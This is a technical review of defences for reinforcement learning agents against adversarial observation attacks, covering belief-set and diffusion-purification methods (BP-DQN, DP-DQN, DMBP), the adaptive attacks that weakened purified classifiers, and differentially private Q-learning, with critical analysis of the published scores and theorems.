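The full ball is often a wasteful list of candidates, since the agent also knows what it saw and did before. Its belief set M_t holds the true states that are still possible at time t. At the start, this is the ball around the first observation. After each action, the agent collects every state that it could have reached from some member of M_t, and keeps those that also lie in the ball around the new observation:

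M_{t+1} = {s′ : P(s′ | s, a_t) > 0 for some s in M_t} ∩ B_ε(s̃_{t+1})

Suppose an agent is in a corridor with numbered cells, and the attacker can misreport its position by up to 2. The agent sees 5, so it may be anywhere from 3 to 7. After it moves one cell to the right, the possible range is 4 to 8. It now sees 9, which on its own would allow 7 to 11. Only 7 and 8 are in both ranges, so the maximin rule considers two states instead of five.

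Computing such intersections exactly is infeasible in large or continuous state spaces, so BP-DQN (Belief-Enriched Pessimistic DQN) approximates the belief set with a particle filter recurrent neural network. The network takes past observations and actions as input and maintains 30 weighted guesses, called particles, which it updates by Bayes' rule as new observations arrive. BP-DQN converts each particle into a prediction of the true state. Sun and Zheng trained the network on 30 games in which a random agent faced random attacks.

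The exact belief set always contains the true state, but a set of 30 learned predictions may not include it. A skilled attacker might also steer the predictions through the observations it supplies. Sun and Zheng leave open how to design such an attack.

The BP-DQN experiments use a 10 × 10 maze, where the agent observes only its own coordinates. It moves half a unit at a time, looking for gold worth 200 points and avoiding a bomb that deducts 50. A small change to the coordinates usually gives another valid position in the maze, so the agent can't detect tampering from a single observation. It needs the history to tell that it could not have reached that position.

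### Frames that cannot occur in the game

With pixel observations, by contrast, almost every frame that a noise attack produces is an invalid state. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a valid state as one that some policy visits with a probability above zero. In Pong, for example, a white bar keeps a brightness of 236/255 throughout play. An attack with a budget of 15/255 can change its pixels to anything from 221/255 to 251/255, and no sequence of moves produces a bar like that. The paper, which Zheng co-wrote, attributes the success of DP-DQN and similar defences to this weakness of norm-bounded noise. Even at 15/255, such noise barely changes what the picture shows.

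The same fact makes the full ball a poor belief set for a video game. At 1/255, each of the 7,056 pixels can take up to three brightness levels, so the ball contains up to 3^7056 frames, nearly all of them impossible in the game. A maximin choice over the whole ball would depend on the Q-network's outputs for frames unlike any it saw in training.

Keeping only the valid frames near the observation would be better, but there is no practical way to list them. Sun and Zheng therefore use a diffusion model to produce a few frames that look valid.

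### How a diffusion model cleans a frame

Diffusion models are best known as image generators. The kind used here is a denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM). Its training data are clean frames to which a fixed procedure adds Gaussian noise in K small steps:

x_i = √(1−β_i) · x_{i−1} + √β_i · z

In this formula, x₀ is the clean frame, z is fresh random noise for every pixel, and β_i sets the amount of noise at step i. With β_i = 0.01, a step scales the previous frame by 0.995 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. After all K steps almost nothing but noise remains. The steps can also be combined into one. If ᾱ_i is the product of all the factors (1−β) up to step i, then

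x_i = √ᾱ_i · x₀ + √(1−ᾱ_i) · z

A neural network z_θ receives the noisy frame x_i and the step number i, and estimates the noise. Training minimises the average squared error, E‖z − z_θ(x_i, i)‖². To keep this error low, the network has to learn the regularities of clean frames. For example, if the bar in Pong has a brightness of 236/255 in every training frame, any deviation from that value is noise.

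The trained model can then run the process backwards. One reverse step removes part of the estimated noise and adds a little new noise:

x_{i−1} = [x_i − β_i/√(1−ᾱ_i) · z_θ(x_i, i)] / √(1−β_i) + √β_i · z

An image generator starts from pure noise and takes all K reverse steps. Diffusion purification starts from an attacked image and takes fewer.

The method comes from work on image classifiers. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds a moderate amount of noise to the attacked image and then removes it with the reverse process. They proved that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones, so enough noise removes the attack, but too much also removes the image's content. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) describes the same trade-off in the number of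 steps, where few steps purify weakly and many lose the image's content.

Nie and colleagues also bounded the L2 distance between the purified image and the clean one. The bound is the size of the attack plus two terms that grow with the amount of noise. It limits the damage that purification can do, but because it is never smaller than the attack, it doesn't prove that purification removes the attack.

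DP-DQN adds little or no noise before cleaning. It starts the reverse process from the altered frame and takes k steps, where k is far smaller than K, because an attack within the budget resembles a small amount of noise. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) takes a similar approach to defending classifiers. It omits the initial noise because that noise could change what the image shows, and reports that DiffPure became more robust without it. The reverse steps still add noise.

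The washing-out proof relies on the initial noise, so it does not apply to a version of DP-DQN that skips that noise. Sun and Zheng instead measured the L2 distance between the true and altered frames in Pong, before and after purifying both. Purification shrank the distance at all three budgets they tried, 1/255, 3/255 and 15/255.

Because every reverse step includes random noise, repeated runs on one altered frame give slightly different results. DP-DQN generates four purified frames this way and uses them as its belief set. They are alternative reconstructions of the same observation, not successive moments in the game. The true frame may not be among them, or even close to any of them. If an attacker moves the ball without leaving any noise, the altered frame looks like an ordinary Pong frame, and the model was trained to leave ordinary frames mostly unchanged.

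### Training, line by line

Before training begins, Sun and Zheng need an ordinary DQN, trained without attacks, and a diffusion model. They train the diffusion model on frames from 30 games that a pre-trained agent played in the clean environment. The robust network Q_r starts as a copy of the ordinary DQN, and so does Q′, the older copy that supplies the training targets. Training then runs for another million frames, repeating these steps:

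1. Simulate the attacker. PGD searches the ball of radius 1/255 around the true frame s_t for the altered frame s̃_t that minimises Q_r(s_t, π(s̃_t)).
2. Optionally, draw Gaussian noise φ for every pixel and add it to s̃_t.
3. Run the reverse process on s̃_t + φ to get four purified frames, which form the belief set M_t.
4. Take the maximin action, argmax_a min_{m ∈ M_t} Q_r(m, a), or occasionally a random one.
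5. Carry out the action in the game and record the reward R_t and the next true frame s_{t+1}.
6. Run the reverse process on the two true frames as well, giving ŝ_t and ŝ_{t+1}.
7. Store ŝ_t, a_t, R_t, ŝ_{t+1} and M_t in the replay buffer, the agent's memory of past transitions.
8. Draw a random batch from the buffer and compute a target y_i for each stored transition. The target is R_i if the game ended there, and otherwise R_i + γ max_a′ min_{m ∈ M_i} Q′(m, a′).
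9. Adjust Q_r to bring Q_r(ŝ_i, a_i) closer to y_i, and at regular intervals copy Q_r into Q′.

In step 1, π is the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest Q-value. The simulated attacker therefore prepares its frame for an agent without a diffusion model or the maximin rule, so this is not an adaptive attack on DP-DQN. An adaptive attack would need gradients through the reverse diffusion steps, and computing them directly takes memory proportional to the number of steps. Nie and colleagues avoided this for DiffPure with the adjoint method, which keeps memory use constant by solving a second equation to get the gradients.

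Step 6 purifies the true frames even though they are already clean. The diffusion model slightly changes clean frames too, and the network will receive only purified frames at test time, so storing purified frames makes the training inputs more similar to the test inputs.

Step 8 makes the values of earlier actions pessimistic too. Suppose an action brings no immediate reward and leads to a situation whose belief set contains states A and B from the example above. With γ = 0.99, the maximin target is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. If the true next state is A, ordinary DQN trained on that state would use 0.99 × 8 = 7.92. The agent learns to assign low values to actions that lead to ambiguous situations, and will avoid them if something safer is available.

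The published formula for this target uses M_i, the belief set for the current observation, but the Bellman equation calls for the value of the next state. As printed, the algorithm uses the stored next frame only to check whether the game has ended. This is probably a notation error, since the paper's formula for ordinary DQN also has s_i where s_{i+1} belongs.

Sun and Zheng also describe a variant for training in an environment that is under attack. It stores purified versions of the altered frames in place of purified true frames. The diffusion model still needs some clean frames to learn from, but they don't have to form complete games.

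### Acting after training

At each step, the trained agent receives a frame, adds noise if the version requires it, generates four purified frames, and takes the maximin action. It does not use the game's earlier frames, so it would not detect an attack just because an object vanished from one frame to the next.

This routine doesn't use the attack budget. It takes the minimum over four purified frames, not over the ball, so the "worst case" is only the worst of four samples. The agent can therefore also face a budget it was not trained for. Sun and Zheng describe the method as agnostic to the budget, and they used the policy trained at 1/255 in every Atari test.

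The purifier's settings changed between tests, however. DP-DQN-O, the version with the standard DDPM, used 10 reverse steps against budgets of 1/255 and 3/255 and 30 steps against 15/255. Extra steps did not lower the score in Sun and Zheng's experiment, so a defender who doesn't know the budget could perhaps always use 30. This would be slower, because each step requires another pass through a large network for every purified frame.

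DP-DQN-F saves time through progressive distillation, which trains a new model to do in one reverse step what the old one did in two. Repeating this reduces a 1,024-step model to 512 steps, then 256, and so on down to 8. Each step of the 64-step model replaces about 16 of the original steps. In Pong, DP-DQN-F processed 93 frames per second, compared with 6.6 for DP-DQN-O.

| | BP-DQN | DP-DQN-O | DP-DQN-F |
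|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Coordinates | Game frame | Game frame |
| Source of the candidates | Recurrent network reading the history | DDPM | Distilled diffusion model |
| Candidates per step | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Noise added before cleaning | None | None | 5/255 in training, 1/255 to 10/255 in tests |
| Reverse steps | None | 10 or 30 | 1 in training, 1 to 4 in tests |

For DP-DQN-F in Pong, Sun and Zheng varied the added noise, the number of steps and the distilled model according to both the type of attack and its budget. In practice, a defender would have to choose one combination without knowing which attack was coming.

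Sun and Zheng did not combine the two sources of candidates. They expect an agent to need both history and purification only against an attacker who changes the meaning of a frame as well as its pixels.

### Theorem 1 and its reach

The paper has one theorem about how much return an agent can lose by being pessimistic. It applies to pessimistic Q-iteration, an idealised procedure that uses the exact transition probabilities and rewards, stores a value for every state-action pair, and updates all of these values in each round. The agent takes its minimum over the entire ball, and the attacker responds optimally.

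The theorem assumes that neighbouring states behave alike. For any two states s₁ and s₂, any action a and any next state s′,

|R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| ≤ l_r ‖s₁ − s₂‖

|P(s′ | s₁, a) − P(s′ | s₂, a)| ≤ l_p ‖s₁ − s₂‖

with constants l_r and l_p. It also assumes that no reward exceeds R_max. (The proof in effect needs a lower limit too, such as −R_max.) Let Q* hold the best values achievable without an attacker, and Qₙ^π the values that the agent really gets under attack with its policy from round n. Then

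limsup_{n→∞} ‖Q* − Qₙ^π‖_∞ ≤ (1+γ)/(1−γ)² · Δ, where Δ = 2εγ (l_r + l_p |S| R_max/(1−γ))

The limit superior appears because the values may go on fluctuating. The theorem bounds how large the gap can remain in the long run.

The expression in brackets, L, limits how fast the Q-values can change from one state to another. The worst state the agent imagines is at most 2ε from the true one, so in the true state its pessimistic action is worth at most 2εL less than the best action. Discounting this by one step gives Δ = γ · 2εL, the largest error that one round of updates can add. Each round also multiplies the existing error by γ, so the total error approaches at most Δ/(1−γ). The loss from acting on these values is at most (1+γ)/(1−γ) times that error, which gives the bound.

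So the worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to ε and is 0 when ε is 0. But the bound's numerical value is of little use. At γ = 0.99, the factor (1+γ)/(1−γ)² is 19,900. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, returns lie between 0 and 100 R_max, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 100 R_max. The bound adds no information once Δ reaches about 0.005 R_max, because 19,900 Δ is then at least 100 R_max.

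Δ is hard to keep that small because it contains |S|, the number of states. The transition term alone is 198 · ε · l_p · |S| · R_max, so ε · l_p · |S| has to stay below about 0.000025. In a deterministic game, an action leads to any given next state with probability 0 or 1. If it leads to different next states from two frames, that probability differs by 1 between them, while their L∞ distance is at most 1, so l_p has to be at least 1. Atari games have far more than a thousand states, but even with a thousand, ε would have to be below 0.000000025, which is more than 150,000 times smaller than 1/255.

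Even a tighter bound would still apply to a different algorithm. DP-DQN estimates its Q-values with a neural network, trains against an approximate attack, and takes its minimum over four diffusion-generated frames, which may not include the true one. No theorem in the paper covers this combination, so DP-DQN is an empirical defence.

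## How DP-DQN fared in its tests, and how hard the tests were

No theorem covers DP-DQN, so the evidence for its robustness is its scores under attack. Sun and Zheng tested it against PGD, MinBest and PA-AD in Pong and Freeway at L∞ budgets of 1/255, 3/255 and 15/255, with ten games per setting. At the largest budget, DP-DQN's scores fell very little, while SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and RADIAL-DQN lost almost every point in Pong. But the paper describes no attack designed to get past the diffusion model, and such attacks on image classifiers have repeatedly done more damage than earlier tests suggested.

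### Scores in Pong and Freeway

| Game | Agent | No attack | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 15/255 | MinBest, 15/255 | PA-AD, 3/255 | PA-AD, 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 | −21 | −19 | −21 |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | −20.8 | −21 | 18.7 | −20 |
| Pong | WocaR-DQN | 21 | 21 | −21 | −21 | 19.7 | −21 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | −21 | −21 | 21 | −19 |
| Pong | DP-DQN-O | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 19.3 | 19.9 | 19.3 |
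| Pong | DP-DQN-F | 20.8 | 20.4 | 18.3 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 18.2 |
| Freeway | DQN | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Freeway | WocaR-DQN | 31.2 | 31.2 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 12.3 | 21.6 |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 33.4 | 33.4 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 33.4 | 21.6 |
| Freeway | DP-DQN-O | 28.8 | 29.1 | 28.9 | 28.6 | 28.3 | 28.8 |
| Freeway | DP-DQN-F | 31.2 | 30.0 | 30.7 | 29.4 | 31.4 | 28.9 |

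In Pong, a PGD attack at 15/255 lowers SA-DQN's score from a perfect 21 to −20.8, while DP-DQN-O's drops only from 19.9 to 19.7. A 40-point gap is convincing even over ten games.

DP-DQN leads all its rivals only at the largest attack budget. At budgets of 1/255 and 3/255, RADIAL-DQN scores 21 in Pong and at least 32.8 in Freeway under all three attacks, beating both versions of DP-DQN. Sun and Zheng put RADIAL-DQN's results in an appendix. At 1/255 in Pong, SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN also score 21 under the PA-AD attack, against 19.9 and 18.6 for the two versions of DP-DQN, although Sun and Zheng claim in their main text that DP-DQN beats the other methods under strong attacks such as PA-AD.

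SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN also seem to have faced an attack budget far larger than the one they were trained for. Sun and Zheng trained both with default settings, and they partly explain the collapse by saying that a policy trained for a budget of 1/255 is ineffective against larger ones. They trained DP-DQN's Q-network at 1/255 too, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but it doesn't show how well SA-DQN would do if its training matched the attack. Sun and Zheng expect interval bounds to be too loose to help at that budget.

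Freeway scores should be compared with a baseline of about 21, which an agent gets by always walking forward. WocaR-DQN and RADIAL-DQN both score exactly 21.6 under every attack at 15/255, as one would expect from agents that no longer respond to the screen. Measured from 21.6, an unattacked DQN gains about 12 points by watching the traffic, and DP-DQN-O gains about 7 under PGD at 15/255. DP-DQN-O scores only 28.8 without an attack, so the attack does not explain the 5-point difference. Sun and Zheng acknowledge a small loss when the attack is weak or absent, and conjecture that no single fixed policy is best against every type of attack.

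The same research group published a second set of Freeway scores in 2025. Sun and colleagues give DP-DQN scores of between 29.0 and 30.8 under the three attacks at 1/255 and 15/255, and 28.5 under a variant of PA-AD that ties each frame's noise to the previous frame's. Four of the scores match the earlier ones for DP-DQN-F, including their standard deviations, so the set is probably mostly a reprint and adds little independent confirmation.

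### A maze where small changes matter

The 10 × 10 maze was a harder test for BP-DQN, which infers the true state from history, because even a norm-bounded change to the observation moves the agent's apparent position. A change of 0.5, the length of one move, can make the agent appear to be on the other side of a wall.

The agent loses a point with each step and the game ends after 100 steps, so an agent that reaches neither the gold nor the bomb scores −100.

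| Agent | No attack | PGD, 0.1 | PGD, 0.5 | MinBest, 0.5 | PA-AD, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 156.5 | 128 | −53 | 98.2 | −35.9 |
| SA-DQN | 20.8 | 46 | −100 | −100 | −67.8 |
| WocaR-DQN | −63 | −100 | −63.2 | −63.2 | −63.2 |
| RADIAL-DQN | −100 | −96.1 | −96.1 | −100 | −100 |
| BP-DQN | 163 | 165 | 176 | 114 | 177.2 |

The three methods that train the agent to keep the same action when its observation changes slightly do worse than an ordinary DQN even without an attack. They rely on nearby observations calling for the same action, but in a maze two nearby positions may need opposite moves. Sun and Zheng suspect that loose interval bounds and the mismatch between training on true states and acting on altered ones also contribute to the poor results.

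BP-DQN does worst against MinBest, the simplest attack, averaging 114 points with a standard deviation of 114. Eight games near 170 and two at −100 would give almost exactly those numbers, so the agent probably failed outright in about two games of ten. PA-AD is supposed to be the strongest of the three attacks, but BP-DQN scores higher under it than with no attack at all, which suggests a poorly trained PA-AD attacker more than an invulnerable agent.

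BP-DQN also depends on being trained without attacks. When Sun and Zheng trained it in a maze under PGD attack, its score fell from 163 to 102 when tested without an attack, and from 177 to 13 when tested under PA-AD at 0.5. They describe the losses from training under attack as small, which better fits their Freeway results, where DP-DQN-F lost one to two points in most tests. Under PA-AD at 15/255, however, it fell from 28.9 to 23.6, close to the score for always walking forward.

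### Where the protection comes from

Sun and Zheng ran an ablation study to see how much each part of the method contributes, comparing the full agents with two reduced versions. The pessimism-only version kept the trained robust network and the maximin rule, but replaced the purified frames or predicted states with random samples from the ball around the altered observation. The denoiser-only version gave one cleaned or predicted state to an ordinary DQN.

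| | Pong, PA-AD at 15/255 | Maze, PGD at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimism only | −21 ± 0 | −71 ± 91 |
| Denoiser or history model only | 18.8 ± 1.6 | 45.7 ± 134 |
| Full method | 19.3 ± 0.8 | 176 ± 16 |

Sun and Zheng conclude that combining both ideas is important. The maze results support this, since adding pessimism to the history model raises the score by 130 points. In Pong, pessimism adds half a point, which is about the uncertainty in comparing two sets of ten games. Nearly all the measured protection in Pong comes from the diffusion model, and an ordinary DQN never trained against an attack gets most of that benefit when it uses the model.

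The −21 for pessimism alone may reflect unfamiliar inputs rather than a weakness in pessimism itself, because the network trained on purified frames and this test gave it frames full of random noise. Pessimism might also matter more against an attacker who can make the purifier return several plausible but conflicting frames. Neither PA-AD in this test nor the other attacks seem to have been aimed at doing that.

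DP-DQN-O takes about 50 hours to train: 1.5 for the diffusion model, 18 for the ordinary DQN and 30 for the pessimistic stage. WocaR-DQN takes the same time on the same machine, and SA-DQN takes 38 hours. The denoiser-only agent that scored 18.8 in Pong in the ablation needs only the first two stages, which take 19.5 hours.

Diffusion makes the trained agent much slower to run. On one graphics card, SA-DQN processed 502 frames per second in Pong and WocaR-DQN 635, but DP-DQN-O processed only 6.6. At about 0.15 seconds per frame, a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover two metres between decisions. DP-DQN-F is faster, at 93 frames per second, but plays less consistently. Its standard deviation in Pong reaches 2.5 points under PA-AD, compared with less than 1 for DP-DQN-O. BP-DQN needs no diffusion model and ran at 192 frames per second in the maze, about a third of SA-DQN's speed there.

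### Settings that changed with the attack

Sun and Zheng say that DP-DQN doesn't need to know the attack budget. This is true of its Q-network, but they adjusted the purifier from test to test.

The only setting changed for DP-DQN-O was the number of reverse steps, and extra steps did no harm in a Freeway test with PGD at 15/255. The Pong scores also suggest that extra steps do no harm, because DP-DQN-O scored between 19.3 and 19.7 with 30 steps at the largest budget, almost as much as it did with 10 steps at the smaller budgets. The claim is therefore plausible for DP-DQN-O.

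The evidence is much weaker for DP-DQN-F in Pong. Sun and Zheng increased the noise they added before cleaning from 3/255 to 5/255 and then 10/255 as the PGD budget rose, but lowered it from 3/255 to 1/255 against MinBest. They also changed the number of reverse steps and the distilled model. If they tried several combinations and kept the best score for each attack, the table overstates what a defender with one fixed setting would get. In Freeway they kept the noise and the model fixed and varied only the number of steps, between 2 and 4.

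### Attacks that overlook the purifier

The PGD attack used in training DP-DQN is computed without the purifier, and the one used in the tests seems to be too. Sun and Zheng describe the test attack with the same objective and ten steps as the training attack, and do not mention gradients through the diffusion model.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Take an input of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a network that outputs 3x₁ − 2x₂. The attacker wants to raise the output and may change each pixel by at most ε. Without a defence, raising x₁ and lowering x₂ adds 5ε. Now put a crude purifier in front of the network that replaces both pixels with their average:

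- An attacker who looks only at the network still raises x₁ and lowers x₂. The average doesn't move, and the attack achieves nothing.
- An attacker who takes the purifier into account raises both pixels. The average rises by ε, and the output rises by 3ε − 2ε = ε.

The purifier has cut the damage from 5ε to ε, but a test with the first attacker would suggest that it had eliminated the damage.

PA-AD may come closer to an adaptive attack than PGD. Its director learns from the agent's actual rewards, so if it trained against the complete DP-DQN agent, it could learn which wrong actions the attack can still cause. But if the actor, which constructs the image, uses gradients from the Q-network alone, the purifier can remove the perturbation whatever action the director chose.

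The scores give some reason to doubt that the attacks were strong. Every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 15/255, so a competent attacker should never do worse with the larger budget. But under PGD in Freeway, DP-DQN-F scored 30.0 at 1/255 and 30.7 at 15/255. In Pong under MinBest, it scored 20.6 at the smaller budget and a perfect 21.0 at the larger. These differences are within the variation between games, and the purifier's settings also changed, but raising the budget fifteenfold did not visibly help the attacker in either case.

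Sun and colleagues also measured how often attacks in Freeway changed DP-DQN's action from the one it would have chosen on the true frame. PGD did so on 3.5% of steps at 1/255 and 3.2% at 15/255. The rate rose from 3.7% to 7.3% for MinBest and from 6.5% to 10.3% for PA-AD. Because purification is random, the attack may not have caused some of these action changes.

The 2025 paper attributes such low rates to norm-bounded noise barely changing the picture, which lets a denoiser restore it. If that fully explains the rates, a better attack within the same budget would also fail. But PGD and MinBest may have failed because they did not take the purifier into account, in which case an attack optimised through the purifier could do much better. Both explanations may be partly true, and the published tests can't distinguish between them.

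### What happened to purified image classifiers

Researchers have run that experiment on image classifiers, where diffusion purification began. An adaptive attack on a purifier such as DiffPure requires enough memory to compute gradients through many reverse steps. It must also account for randomness, because the gradient from one run depends partly on the noise drawn in that run. Attackers usually do this by averaging the gradients from many runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

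Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, examined how earlier work had tested such defences. To calculate gradients, they approximated the purifier with a surrogate process that needed less computation. They then compared PGD with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks for testing classifiers. PGD was more effective against purification, so a defence that had withstood AutoAttack could be less robust than reported. They recommended a stricter test and proposed adding the noise on a gradual schedule, which improved robustness under that test.

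Later that year, *DiffAttack* (2023) gave the attacker a better objective. An attack that considers only the classifier's final answer has to send its gradient back through the entire purification process, and the gradient may be poor by the time it reaches the image. *DiffAttack* adds a loss at intermediate steps that favours perturbations that push the purifier's reconstruction off course. The attack worked best when these steps were spread evenly through the process. To save memory, it recomputes the process one segment at a time. It outperformed existing adaptive attacks by a large margin. The experiments also showed that a moderate diffusion length helps the defender, in line with the trade-off Nie and colleagues described.

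Even after this, *ADBM* (2024) judged the adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient. Its own simple attack runs PGD with the full gradient of the purification process, recomputing intermediate results to fit in memory, and uses many EOT samples and iterations. The researchers ran it three times on 512 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They also proposed a new purifier, the adversarial diffusion bridge model, trained to turn attacked images back into clean ones.

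In classifier research, better attacks kept exposing weaknesses that earlier tests had missed, and defenders kept responding with better purifiers. Purification may still be useful, but this history shows that a purifier's score against an attack that doesn't account for it is nearly worthless as an estimate of its worst-case performance.

It is hard to predict from this how much DP-DQN would lose to an adaptive attack. A Pong frame has a few objects of fixed brightness on a plain background, so it is much easier to restore than a photograph. At 15/255, an attacker also can't hide an object that stands out clearly from its background. But in the Pong ablation, nearly all of the protection came from the purifier, so an attacker who can steer the purifier faces little other defence.

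The experiment looks feasible. DP-DQN-F takes one to four reverse steps, so computing its full gradient needs far less memory than computing DiffPure's. The minimum over four purified frames is not a major obstacle, because the attacker can follow the gradient of whichever frame currently gives the minimum and average over repeated draws. The attack also doesn't have to run at game speed, since a researcher can pause the game between frames.

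### DMBP, which denoises with history

DP-DQN cleans each frame without using earlier ones, whereas the Diffusion Model-Based Predictor (*DMBP*; Yang and Xu, 2024) conditions its diffusion model on earlier steps. It is designed for agents that learn offline, from a fixed set of recorded experience, with no chance to practise against an attacker. It denoises lists of measurements, such as a robot's joint positions, before they reach an existing agent, which needs no retraining.

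At each step, DMBP receives the altered observation, the agent's last action and its own estimates of the previous states. It scales the observation to match a chosen noise level and runs the reverse process from there. At every reverse step, the network that predicts the noise also takes the past estimates and the last action as input, so it can favour states the agent could plausibly have reached. DMBP does this 50 times in parallel and averages the results. The agent acts on that average, which DMBP adds to its past estimates for the next step.

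DP-DQN keeps its four candidates separate and guards against the worst one, whereas DMBP averages the possibilities into a single estimate. Yang and Xu criticise training against the worst case as over-conservative. The Freeway results partly support this criticism, since DP-DQN-O scores five points below an ordinary DQN when there is no attack. But an average can mislead if the candidates are far apart. For example, the average of two possible positions on either side of a wall can be inside the wall.

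Relying on past estimates creates another problem, because an error at one step becomes part of the evidence at the next. A standard diffusion model would train on true histories and then have to work with its own imperfect ones. Yang and Xu therefore train over a stretch of M steps with this loss:

L = ‖z_t − z_θ(x_t, a_{t−1}, h_{t−1})‖² + Σ_{m=t+1}^{t+M−1} ‖z_m − z_θ(x_m, a_{m−1}, ĥ_{m−1})‖²

Here x_t is the true state at time t with random noise z_t added, and z_θ is the network's estimate of that noise. The history h contains true states, and ĥ replaces those from time t onwards with the network's own reconstructions. The sum penalises the network for later mistakes that follow from earlier ones, so it learns to recover from an inaccurate history.

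Sun and colleagues adapted DMBP to images, gave it a history of four steps, and used it to protect agents trained with PPO. In Pong, PGD at 1/255 cut the unprotected agent's score from 21 to −21, while the protected agent scored 20.8. They also tested it on a highway driving task with continuous control, using an attack that changes the agent's action as much as possible. The unprotected agent's score fell from 23.3 to 2.7, and the protected agent's fell from 22.5 to 16.8. The Pong result is little evidence that the defence withstands strong attacks, because SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and RADIAL-DQN also withstand PGD at 1/255.

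DMBP needs information about the disturbance as well. According to *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025), the user has to set the number of diffusion steps by hand for each scale and type of noise. That study tried a range of settings at test time and reported the best, so its DMBP scores may be biased in the same way as DP-DQN-F's in Pong. It also found that a straightforward use of DMBP relies on knowing the true initial state and performed poorly in its tests, where the observations could have a constant offset. A history of observations helps the agent notice a sudden jump, but the history can be perfectly consistent if every observation is wrong by the same amount from the start.

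## Differentially private Q-learning, what it hides and what it leaves unprotected

The attackers in the previous sections want the agent to act badly. Differential privacy deals with an attacker who wants to learn something about the agent's training data, such as a patient's medical record. *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes* (Yang-Zhao and Ng, 2024) calls its differentially private DQN "DP-DQN", the same name as Sun and Zheng's defence. Private training limits how much any one piece of training data can influence the agent, but this doesn't by itself make the agent hard to fool with an observation attack, which starts after training has ended.

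### A limit on what one record can reveal

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in a single record. A randomised algorithm M is (ε_p, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set Z of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ Z) ≤ exp(ε_p) · P(M(D′) ∈ Z) + δ

The privacy parameter ε_p is unrelated to the attack budget ε. A smaller ε_p means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

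Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients who have a certain disease. The true count is 101 if Anna has it and 100 if she doesn't. *More Than Privacy*, a survey by Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2020), describes a standard method that adds random noise from a Laplace distribution to the count. The scale of the noise is the most that one record can change the answer, here 1, divided by ε_p, so with ε_p = 0.5 the scale is 2. The published number is then 101 or more with a probability of 50% if Anna has the disease and 30.3% if she doesn't. The ratio is 1.65, or exp(0.5), which is the most that differential privacy allows for this ε_p. A reader who thought both cases equally likely can therefore become at most 62% sure that Anna has the disease.

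Each further release weakens the guarantee. Ten such counts together have an ε_p of 5, which allows a ratio of 148. But later calculations on a published number can't weaken the guarantee, as long as they don't use the original records.

For a learning agent, M is the whole training procedure, and its output is the trained network. The definition of a neighbour depends on what the designer wants to hide.

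### Wang and Hegde's noisy value function

Wang and Hegde (2019), in *Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous Spaces*, wanted to hide the reward function. A recommendation system, for example, may get its rewards from users' histories, and someone who queries its value function often enough might work out what those users like. Wang and Hegde call two reward functions r and r′ neighbours if they differ by at most 1 for every state and action. Neighbours can therefore differ in every reward the agent receives, which is a much larger change than swapping one record.

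A trained Q-function can be queried at any state, and a continuous state space has infinitely many. Noise calibrated to a fixed number of queries would have to grow as that number increased. Wang and Hegde instead add a random function drawn from a Gaussian process to the Q-function, so the privacy guarantee covers any number of queries. The noise at states x and y has correlation exp(−β|x − y|), where β sets how quickly the noise changes between states.

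Training follows the usual DQN procedure with a noise function g_a for each action a. The agent takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + g_a(s). It then adjusts the network to bring Q(s, a) + g_a(s) closer to

r + γ max_a′ [Q(s′, a′) + g_a′(s′)]

Wang and Hegde recommend drawing new noise functions for every batch, which gave better results than keeping the same ones. Their theorem states how large the noise's standard deviation σ has to be:

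σ ≥ √(2(T/B) ln(e + ε_p/δ)) · H/ε_p

T is the number of training steps and B is the batch size, so T/B is the number of updates. H is the square of the most that one update can differ, in a suitable norm, between two neighbouring reward functions. The theorem also adds a small amount to δ to account for the chance that the noise is unusually large.

The experiments use one small task. The agent's state is its position between 0 and 1, and its two actions move it left or right by a random distance of up to 0.25. The reward is 0.5 − |s − 0.5|, which is highest in the middle. Each of the 100 training episodes lasts 50 steps. With more noise, the agent needed more samples to reach the same return, averaged over ten runs. At ε_p = 0.9 and 0.45, the method clearly outperformed two other ways of hiding the reward function, one that adds noise to each reward and one that adds it to the network's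 gradients. At 0.45, neither alternative improved during training.

These results are hard to reconcile with the guarantee. If the task rewarded the edges instead, with r′ = |s − 0.5|, the two reward functions would never differ by more than 0.5. That makes them neighbours, so an observer should have trouble telling which one the agent learned from. But a good agent's choice at position 0.1 reveals the reward function, because it goes right if the middle is rewarded and left if the edge is. If the method learns both tasks equally well, ε_p = 0.9 allows at most about 71% of training runs to end with the correct choice there. Wang and Hegde report that with moderate noise their agent tends to converge to a nearly optimal return, which suggests that it had less privacy than stated.

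The noise formula also raises doubts. As in the hospital example, noise should scale with the largest possible difference, not with its square, and the last line of Wang and Hegde's proof has √H where the theorem has H. With the settings that produce their noise level for ε_p = 0.9, H is about 0.0072, so the theorem gives a σ of 0.31 and the proof gives 3.7. The experiments used 0.32. If the proof's version is right, that was too little noise, which may partly explain the method's lead over its rivals.

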